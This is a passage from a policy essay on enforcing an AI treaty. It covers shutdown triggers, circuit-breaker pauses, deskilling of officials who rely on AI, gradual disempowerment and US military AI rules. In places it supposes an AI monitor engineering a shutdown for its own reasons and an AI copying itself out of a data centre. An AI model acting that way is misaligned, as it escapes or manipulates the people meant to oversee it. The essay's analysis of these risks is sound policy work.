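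A less obvious drawback is that the order can give the monitor real authority over which sites lose power, even if a minister signs off on every shutdown. Suppose the order says to cut the power to any undeclared site where the monitor puts the chance of forbidden training above 90%. Governments may have debated that threshold for months, and choosing it was a real decision. But on the day of the alarm, officials only have to check whether the monitor's estimate is above 90%.

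A rule like this can also be manipulated. A violator that knows the threshold can try to keep its site just below it, at 89%. A hostile country could plant evidence at a rival's civilian data centre so that the treaty body acts against it. And if the monitor has its own reasons to want a site shut down, it could trigger the shutdown without persuading anyone.

Governments could reduce the danger by choosing triggers that a person can check in a day. Examples are a host's refusal to admit inspectors for 48 hours, or the discovery of a large undeclared data centre. An official can confirm either without knowing how an AI analyses power signals. These triggers would miss some violations that a sophisticated monitor would catch, but officials would understand what they were approving.

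The default when officials don't respond also matters. Soldiers can be ordered to act unless an official objects within a day, or to act only if an official agrees. The Iran deal used the first approach, with sanctions returning if nobody acted. This is reasonable for sanctions, which governments can lift again. With a military strike, it could start a war because a message was lost or a minister was in hospital.

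### Pausing first

Stock exchanges have a gentler way to handle events that move too fast for people. If the S&P 500 index of American shares falls 7% below the previous day's close, trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13%, and at 20% it stops for the rest of the day. These circuit breakers, which regulators introduced after the crash of 1987, halted trading four times in March 2020.

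A pause in trading gives people time to find out whether a fall in prices is a panic or a sensible reaction to bad news. If the pause was unnecessary, trading resumes with little harm done. Even a short pause can help. During the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, the Chicago exchange's computers stopped trading in the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The price then steadied and began to recover, though many individual shares kept falling for several minutes.

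An AI treaty could use the same idea in declared data centres whose owners had agreed to install a switch. Companies regularly save their progress during training, so a pause would lose little work. If 10,000 chips rent for $2 an hour each, stopping them for three days costs about $1.4 million. Bombing ten innocent sites for each guilty one would be a disaster, but pausing them would cost about $14 million, which treaty members could refund.

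This arrangement would depart somewhat from the advice-only plan, since a machine would be using a mild form of force without human approval. But the machine wouldn't need to be an advanced AI. Anybody can check whether an index has fallen 7%, and a data centre's switch could depend on something just as simple, such as a power reading or a broken seal. People would then decide whether to end the pause or do something more drastic. The pause would have to last until they finished their checks, which would take days rather than minutes.

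Circuit breakers can also backfire. China introduced them in January 2016, with a 15-minute pause after a 5% fall and an early close after 7%. Many investors seem to have sold faster because they feared trading was about to stop. On 7 January the market closed within half an hour of opening, and regulators suspended the system after four trading days. A violator that expected a pause might likewise hurry to copy its model to another site, so the switch would have to cut the data centre's outside connections as well as stop the chips.

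None of this would work at the mine, because its owners never agreed to a switch. Somebody would have to go there, or attack the power supply from a distance, and a host government could easily see either as an act of war. Automatic pauses suit declared sites, where a large and sudden violation is most likely, but people still have to decide whether to use force against hidden sites.

### Decisions made in minutes

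Armed forces already keep people in charge of some decisions that must be made within minutes. A missile flies from Russia to the United States in about half an hour, and by the time officers have detected it and briefed the president, ten minutes or less may remain for a decision. Shanahan notes that leaders would have days or weeks in other nuclear crises. But he warns that in a real crisis there may be no time to ask how AI shaped the intelligence, so he wants officials to study that question in advance.

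People have sometimes coped well with such deadlines. On 9 November 1979, American warning computers showed a massive Soviet attack because someone had fed them data from a training exercise. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and established within about six minutes that the attack wasn't real. They could do this quickly because the stations were already staffed and were separate from the warning computers.

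The crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg had no working checks. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December 2024, in the Red Sea, the ship fired two missiles within about a minute at two of the US Navy's own F/A-18 jets. According to the Marine Corps Times's account of the Navy's investigation, one missile hit a jet after its two crew members had ejected, and the other passed a plane-length or two behind the second jet.

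The mistake took much longer than a minute to develop. The system for telling friendly aircraft from hostile ones had been failing for weeks, and the data link between the ships and jets had gone down for about three hours that evening. The crew believed both were working and that all friendly aircraft had landed. Somebody had labelled the two jets "unknown", and the ship mistook at least one of them for a cruise missile. The captain had been surprised to learn that strike jets were now helping with air defence, and had called superiors to voice concern.

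The published account doesn't involve AI, so the case is evidence only about human speed. An extra five minutes might have let the crew reach the pilots by radio, but would have achieved little if the crew had spent it looking at the same wrong labels. The preceding weeks mattered most, because the Navy could have used them to repair the equipment and give the ships more training together. One official said the ships had never had a chance to sail as a group for longer than two days.

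The ship was also slow to stop firing. Someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us," but the officer in charge of the watch took almost five minutes to order a ceasefire. If enforcers of an AI treaty rely on orders approved in advance, they will need to be able to cancel an order faster than it can be carried out. That is possible if cutting the power takes five days, but not if a cyberattack takes seconds.

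Governments have kept the decision to use nuclear weapons with people, even when deadlines are short. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people should keep this control. Submarines help make this possible. A country whose submarines would survive a first strike doesn't have to launch before the enemy's missiles land, so its leader can wait to find out whether the warning was real. Shanahan worries that AI could weaken this protection by making submarines easier to find.

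### Threats that suit human speed

Human enforcers can act quickly enough to deal with some violations of an AI treaty but not others. The breakout times in this table are rough judgements based on the estimates above.

| Threat | Likely breakout time | Who could respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| A hidden project with about 1% of the world's chips, while algorithms improve slowly | Years | People, with full deliberation |
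| The same project, found near the end | Days or weeks | People, if they have prepared the action |
| A government that openly turns its data centres to forbidden research | Weeks to a year | People, with AI monitoring and a prepared action; an automatic pause would give them longer |
| An AI copying itself out of a data centre, or a large cyberattack | Seconds to hours | Automatic defences only, with people deciding what to do next |

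An advice-only plan has a gap for the last kind of threat, because if people must approve every disconnection, they will approve some after the AI has escaped. But cutting a cable for an hour is brief and reversible, so it is among the easiest measures to leave to a machine. The hardest case is a violation that is fast, hidden and stoppable only by violence, because officials must then either act on evidence they can't check or give up the chance to act.

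Slowing AI development makes that case rarer. It also makes enforcement more reliable when people already have enough time on average. Suppose inspectors visit a suspect site every 30 days, each visit has an even chance of exposing a violation, and the other three steps take 58 days as before. If breakout takes a year, ten visits come early enough to help, and the chance that all ten fail is about one in 1,000. If it takes four months, only two do, and both will fail a quarter of the time. If it takes 36 days, no visit is early enough. (This treats the visits as independent, which is too hopeful if the violator has a trick that works every time.)

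Researchers disagree about what to slow down. The MIRI researchers would halt both training and research. Plan A's mix of slower algorithms and far more chips lengthens breakout time for a hidden project but shortens it for a government that withdraws. Some critics would rather limit the chips. A commenter on *AI 2040* suggests dismantling the factories that make advanced chips and the machines those factories depend on. Almost any government could respond within the 10 to 20 years that the commenter estimates rebuilding everything would take.

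Kokotajlo replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but it would make hidden projects more dangerous. A secret stock of 100,000 chips gives little advantage when everyone else has billions, but might give a large one when nobody else has any. The commenter answered that even a very capable secret AI would need factories and robots before it could threaten other countries, and that these would be hard to hide in a world without an AI industry.

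## Would the arrangement last?

Slowing AI development gives enforcers more time to act, but they also have to stay ready for longer. Plan A's delay lasts about ten years, and the MIRI researchers set no end date for theirs. If human enforcement had a 5% chance of breaking down each year, it would have a 60% chance of surviving ten years and an 8% chance of surviving fifty. It could break down if officials forget how to judge a case, a rival hands its own decisions to AI, or the people with the weapons stop obeying the rules.

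### Skills that officials stop using

An official who reviews an AI's report practises judging somebody else's answer, but not deciding what evidence to collect, working out what it means or choosing a response under pressure. People learn to judge such work largely by doing it. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that operators of an automated plant have to take over when something unusual happens, which is when they most need skill, but that automation has removed the daily practice that maintains it. She added that early automated plants relied on people who had once run plants by hand, and that later operators wouldn't have that experience. The first officials to enforce an AI treaty might likewise be much better at it than their successors.

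The decline could be hard to notice. In the earlier example of a human veto, officials reject 5 of 10 wrong recommendations and 9 of 90 right ones, or 14 in total. If their skill declined until they caught only 2 of the wrong ones, while still rejecting 9 right ones, they would reject 11 in total. The committee would look almost as independent to an outsider as before. But the veto would now do more good than harm only if a wrongful attack was more than 4.5 times as damaging as an unanswered violation, up from 1.8 times.

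Some of the best measurements come from colonoscopy, in which software can mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without such software at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics began using it routinely. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before the software arrived and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards.

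The drop is unlikely to be pure chance, but the study couldn't show that AI caused it. The study didn't randomly assign patients to have AI or not, so the later patients may have had fewer growths to find. The clinics also did many more colonoscopies in the later period, so doctors may have missed more growths because they were tired. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, classifies results from before-and-after studies like this one as able to suggest a hypothesis but not confirm it. The doctors also may not have lost any knowledge. According to *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy*, it remains uncertain whether changes in focus or in where doctors look explain the drop.

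A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres, so the Norwegian percentages aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

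| Share of colonoscopies in which doctors found a growth | Before AI | With AI | Without AI again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway, experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Poland, experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not part of this comparison | 22.4% |

Pedersen and colleagues had hoped the improvement would persist, but after adjusting for differences between patients, they found that the inexperienced doctors did about as well at the end as at the start. These doctors therefore neither learned much from using AI nor lost skill. But they were also gaining experience during the study, which could have hidden a small loss of skill, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. Among experienced doctors, a decline of about five percentage points is within the margin of error. A decline in Norway as steep as the Polish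 one looks unlikely.

These studies probably understate the danger to treaty officials. The Norwegian doctors each did between 69 and 312 colonoscopies with AI while still holding the instrument and examining the bowel themselves. Under an advice-only plan, officials might leave the whole analysis to AI for ten years.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots could still control the aircraft fairly well by hand, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising instrument failures. Officials would need skills more like those last three than like spotting a polyp. The study was small, though, and nobody seems to have measured how quickly officials lose the ability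 to judge intelligence.

### When a rival lets AI act

A state that requires an hour of deliberation before each strike is at a disadvantage if a rival's AI can approve one within a minute. The slower state must copy its rival or expect to lose any war between them, although both would have been safer if neither had let AI approve strikes.

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues applied similar reasoning to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human work and thought, so they can't neglect people too badly. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, these systems no longer need people, and deliberate steering becomes weaker too. A government funded by taxes on AI companies, for example,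 has less reason to listen to its citizens than one funded by taxes on their wages.

Changes in one part of society then speed up changes in the others. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of that profit on changing laws and public opinion so they can replace more. Companies and governments that hold out lose ground to those that join in. All this can happen without any AI disobeying an order or conspiring with another AI. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of human influence could become permanent and might even lead to human extinction. They also think nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the loss.

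Officials who argued with the AI would slow everyone down, and impatient governments could replace them with officials who didn't. An advice-only plan could therefore keep enforcement in human hands but lose the people willing to question the AI's advice.

RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) describes Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon's mathematical model of this kind of drift. They track how the numbers of people and AIs change in the groups that can carry a decision. People can lose control because AI replaces them as decision-makers or joins them as a member. They can also keep every vote and still lose control if AI chooses the options they see.

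AI advice can largely determine enforcement decisions before most of the people making them defer to it. Suppose a nine-member enforcement council decides by majority, and four members always vote as the AI recommends. The recommendation then needs only one more vote. If the other five members vote independently and are each equally likely to vote either way, it passes 97% of the time.

The economist Tyler Cowen was unconvinced by *Gradual Disempowerment*. He expected AI to be fairly decentralised, with checks and balances and plenty of human owners, and saw no real argument that AIs would collude against people. Kulveit and colleagues don't assume collusion, so that objection doesn't apply to their argument. His point about ownership is stronger, because shareholders rarely run the companies they own yet still get the profits. But shareholders rely on courts and police to protect their property.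 If AI also ran the police, owners would have nobody else to turn to for protection, so enforcement should be among the last things people hand over.

Another possible reply is that people could ask trustworthy AI advisers what was going wrong and use them to keep up with competitors. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest developing AI delegates to represent people's interests. Honest delegates would help, but they couldn't end a military race on their own, because somebody would still have to get the rivals to agree.

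A working AI treaty would be evidence against the gloomiest version of the argument, since its members would already have stopped one race. Governments have also given up some weapons in advance, such as lasers designed to blind soldiers, which they banned in 1995. But faster decisions might determine who wins a war, which blinding lasers were never going to do. Verifying that officers were making real decisions would also be harder than counting chips in a data centre.

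### Enforcers with aims of their own

Even if no rival turned to AI, human enforcement would depend on people who can change sides. In July 2023, Niger's presidential guard detained the elected president it was supposed to protect, and its commander took power. Control of a treaty force able to destroy any data centre in the world would be much more valuable than control of Niger.

Enforcers can also use their position for purposes other than enforcement. American newspapers reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. After such a discovery, a country can plausibly call any inspector a spy, even when it has something to hide. Human inspectors under an AI treaty would see a rival's most valuable chips and might learn about its methods, so their own governments would be tempted to ask them for intelligence as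 well as a report on compliance.

Sometimes enforcers don't want to act. In November 2003, European Union finance ministers in effect suspended proceedings against France and Germany for running excessive budget deficits, although the rules existed to prevent such deficits. The MIRI researchers' agreement could face a harder case, because violations by its two leading members, the United States and China, would be the most dangerous and the hardest to punish.

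A second force can help when the first one refuses. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the National Guard to keep nine black students out of a Little Rock school that a federal court had ordered to admit them. President Eisenhower took the Guard out of the governor's control and sent army paratroopers to escort the students in.

The need for human cooperation is a check on coups, but anyone who can block an illegal order can also block a legal one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person carries out 95% of lawful orders and 70% of unlawful ones, and that people decide independently.

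| Who must carry out the order | Lawful orders that succeed | Unlawful orders that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 95% | 70% |
| Five people, all of whom must agree | 77% | 17% |
| Two separate teams of five, either of which is enough | 95% | 31% |

A single team of five stops most unlawful orders but also fails to carry out almost a quarter of lawful ones. Adding a second team makes lawful enforcement as reliable as it was with one person, and the two teams still stop more than twice as many unlawful orders as one person did. This works much less well if both teams come from the same regiment or believe the same false briefing.

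People who betray their duties commonly do so for money or out of fear for their families, and an AI enforcer would have neither motive. But if the two teams were copies of one model, a fault that made the first disobey would probably affect the second too.

### Promises between Washington and Beijing

The 2024 statement by Presidents Biden and Xi covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, and Shanahan points out that it isn't binding. It also leaves AI free to shape what leaders know when they decide. A draft of the US State Department's declaration on military AI went further, calling for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons, but the published version doesn't mention nuclear weapons. The word "informing" was important for an advice-only plan because it would have covered the advice leaders receive as well as the use of the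 weapons.

In November 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi reached a broader but vaguer understanding in Shenzhen. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, gives Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's description of it. He first said that people should always be involved in any military decision AI makes, then that neither side should launch a "major military operation" without a person involved. The second version covers much less, because most uses of force aren't major operations. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

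Under either version, even the officers who reportedly spent 20 seconds on each target in Gaza would count as involved. If Washington or Beijing violated the spirit of the understanding in that way, the other would have trouble proving it, or even identifying which words had been violated.

The two governments have made more practical progress on talking during an emergency. In September, they agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). If American forces were about to board a Chinese ship because of a false report, a working channel could give China a chance to explain what the ship was carrying. But the channel wouldn't require either side to keep people in command.

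### The Pentagon's rule and its plans

The main American rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, which says that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. It doesn't require a person to approve each strike. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has never had a clear definition. Tan's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) finds no agreement on the meaning of "autonomous weapons," the rule's subject. Because the directive is its own, the department can rewrite it without asking Congress.

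In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved text for the annual defence bill that would turn much of the directive into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise the systems, intervene and switch to manual control. The military would record the data and logic behind each choice of target and keep a central log of failures and near misses. The text would ban using AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon, but not for choosing nuclear targets, which a separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would have prohibited.

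After Minab, investigators could have used the records to see what each reviewer knew, and a log of near misses might have included the Chinese ship. But the committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and the Arms Control Association says a proposed budget would cut funding for the office that tests these systems by two thirds.

The text wasn't yet law that autumn. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (2026), the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, but the Senate version had only cleared committee. A week later, the Center for American Progress's *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging Congress to include robust limits.

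Meanwhile the Pentagon has been moving quickly in the other direction. In its January strategy, it called for an "AI-first" force and said the department must accept that moving too slowly was a greater risk than imperfect alignment. In June, the president directed the military and national security agencies to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). On 30 September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread autonomous and robotic systems through the armed forces. He promised the "fastest peacetime shift in modern military history" (Weeks, 2026, *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’*).

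The command doesn't exist yet. According to a memo of 30 November obtained by Vincent (2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*), it is due to begin operating on 1 October 2027, and the deadline for proposing a commander is 7 January. Creating the command requires an act of Congress, but the memo says that without legislation the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon could thus start much of the work without a congressional debate, in which lawmakers might attach conditions.

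None of this abolishes human judgement. The mission that Vincent quotes is mainly about building cheap unmanned equipment quickly, and a person can make every decision for a remotely piloted drone. But large numbers of drones create pressure to hand over those decisions. Twenty operators with 20 drones can each watch one target closely, but with 2,000 drones each operator has 100 to watch, and the easiest solution is to let the drones choose targets. The directive might permit that, depending on how someone interprets "appropriate".

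### Measures that could slow the decline

Officials could regularly practise without AI. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the mid-2000s and brought it back about ten years later, partly because the Navy worried that an enemy could disrupt satellite navigation. In 2013 American aviation regulators encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often. A treaty body could borrow the design of the Norwegian trial. It would take AI away from some officials for a few months, give them old cases with known answers, and compare their scores with earlier scores. Another team could keep using the AI so that nobody missed a real violation in the meantime.

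Courses about AI are a poor substitute. Sánchez cites a trial in which doctors trained in AI literacy still followed a model's wrong advice. Boudreaux says in RAND's interview that he sets out his own ideas before asking a model anything, and that habit might work better. Officials could record their own estimate for a suspect site before consulting the AI, which would keep them in practice and leave evidence of how often the AI changed their minds.

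People could also keep collecting and interpreting some of the evidence. The international organisation that watches for nuclear tests has worked this way for decades. Computers combine signals from its seismic and other stations into a first list of events, and human analysts remove false ones and add some that the computers missed. This gives the analysts daily practice at the whole task. Once AI made these corrections more accurately than the analysts, their work would be an obvious target for budget cuts, so a treaty might need to guarantee the funding.

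The rate at which officials refuse or reverse recommendations takes little effort to publish but is easy to misread. The US court that approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents refused only about a dozen of some 34,000 government applications between 1979 and 2012, and critics called it a rubber stamp. Its presiding judge replied in 2013 that about a quarter of applications in one three-month period had changed substantially during review.

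In the veto example, officials whose skill had declined refused 11 recommendations in 100. If they had kept their skill and the AI had improved until only 1 recommendation in 100 was wrong, they would have refused between 10 and 11. The published rate would therefore be almost the same in both cases. To show which had happened, the treaty body would also have to publish how many planted errors the officials caught. No armed force appears to publish either figure for targets that AI recommends. RAND suggests tracking refusals, the time people have to decide and the range of decisions AI handles. Its researchers are still developing "agency audits" to assess how new models affect human decision-making.

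Legislators have more experience with expiry dates. The Patriot Act of 2001 put time limits on several surveillance powers, which Congress renewed repeatedly. In 2015 it narrowed one that the government had used to collect phone records in bulk, and in 2020 it let that power lapse. The authorisation to use force that Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001 has no expiry date, and presidents have relied on it to fight groups that didn't exist at the time.

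For a treaty, the time limit should apply to powers that governments have delegated to AI, such as pausing chips in a declared data centre. If it applied to the whole enforcement system, a violator could wait for it to run out. When a delegated power expired, it would return to people, which would help only if they could still use it. Legislators could therefore require officials to pass an exercise without AI shortly before any vote on renewal. If the officials failed, the power would still expire, and the treaty body would need a slower fallback, such as keeping the site's chips switched off until it had trained enough people to judge the case.
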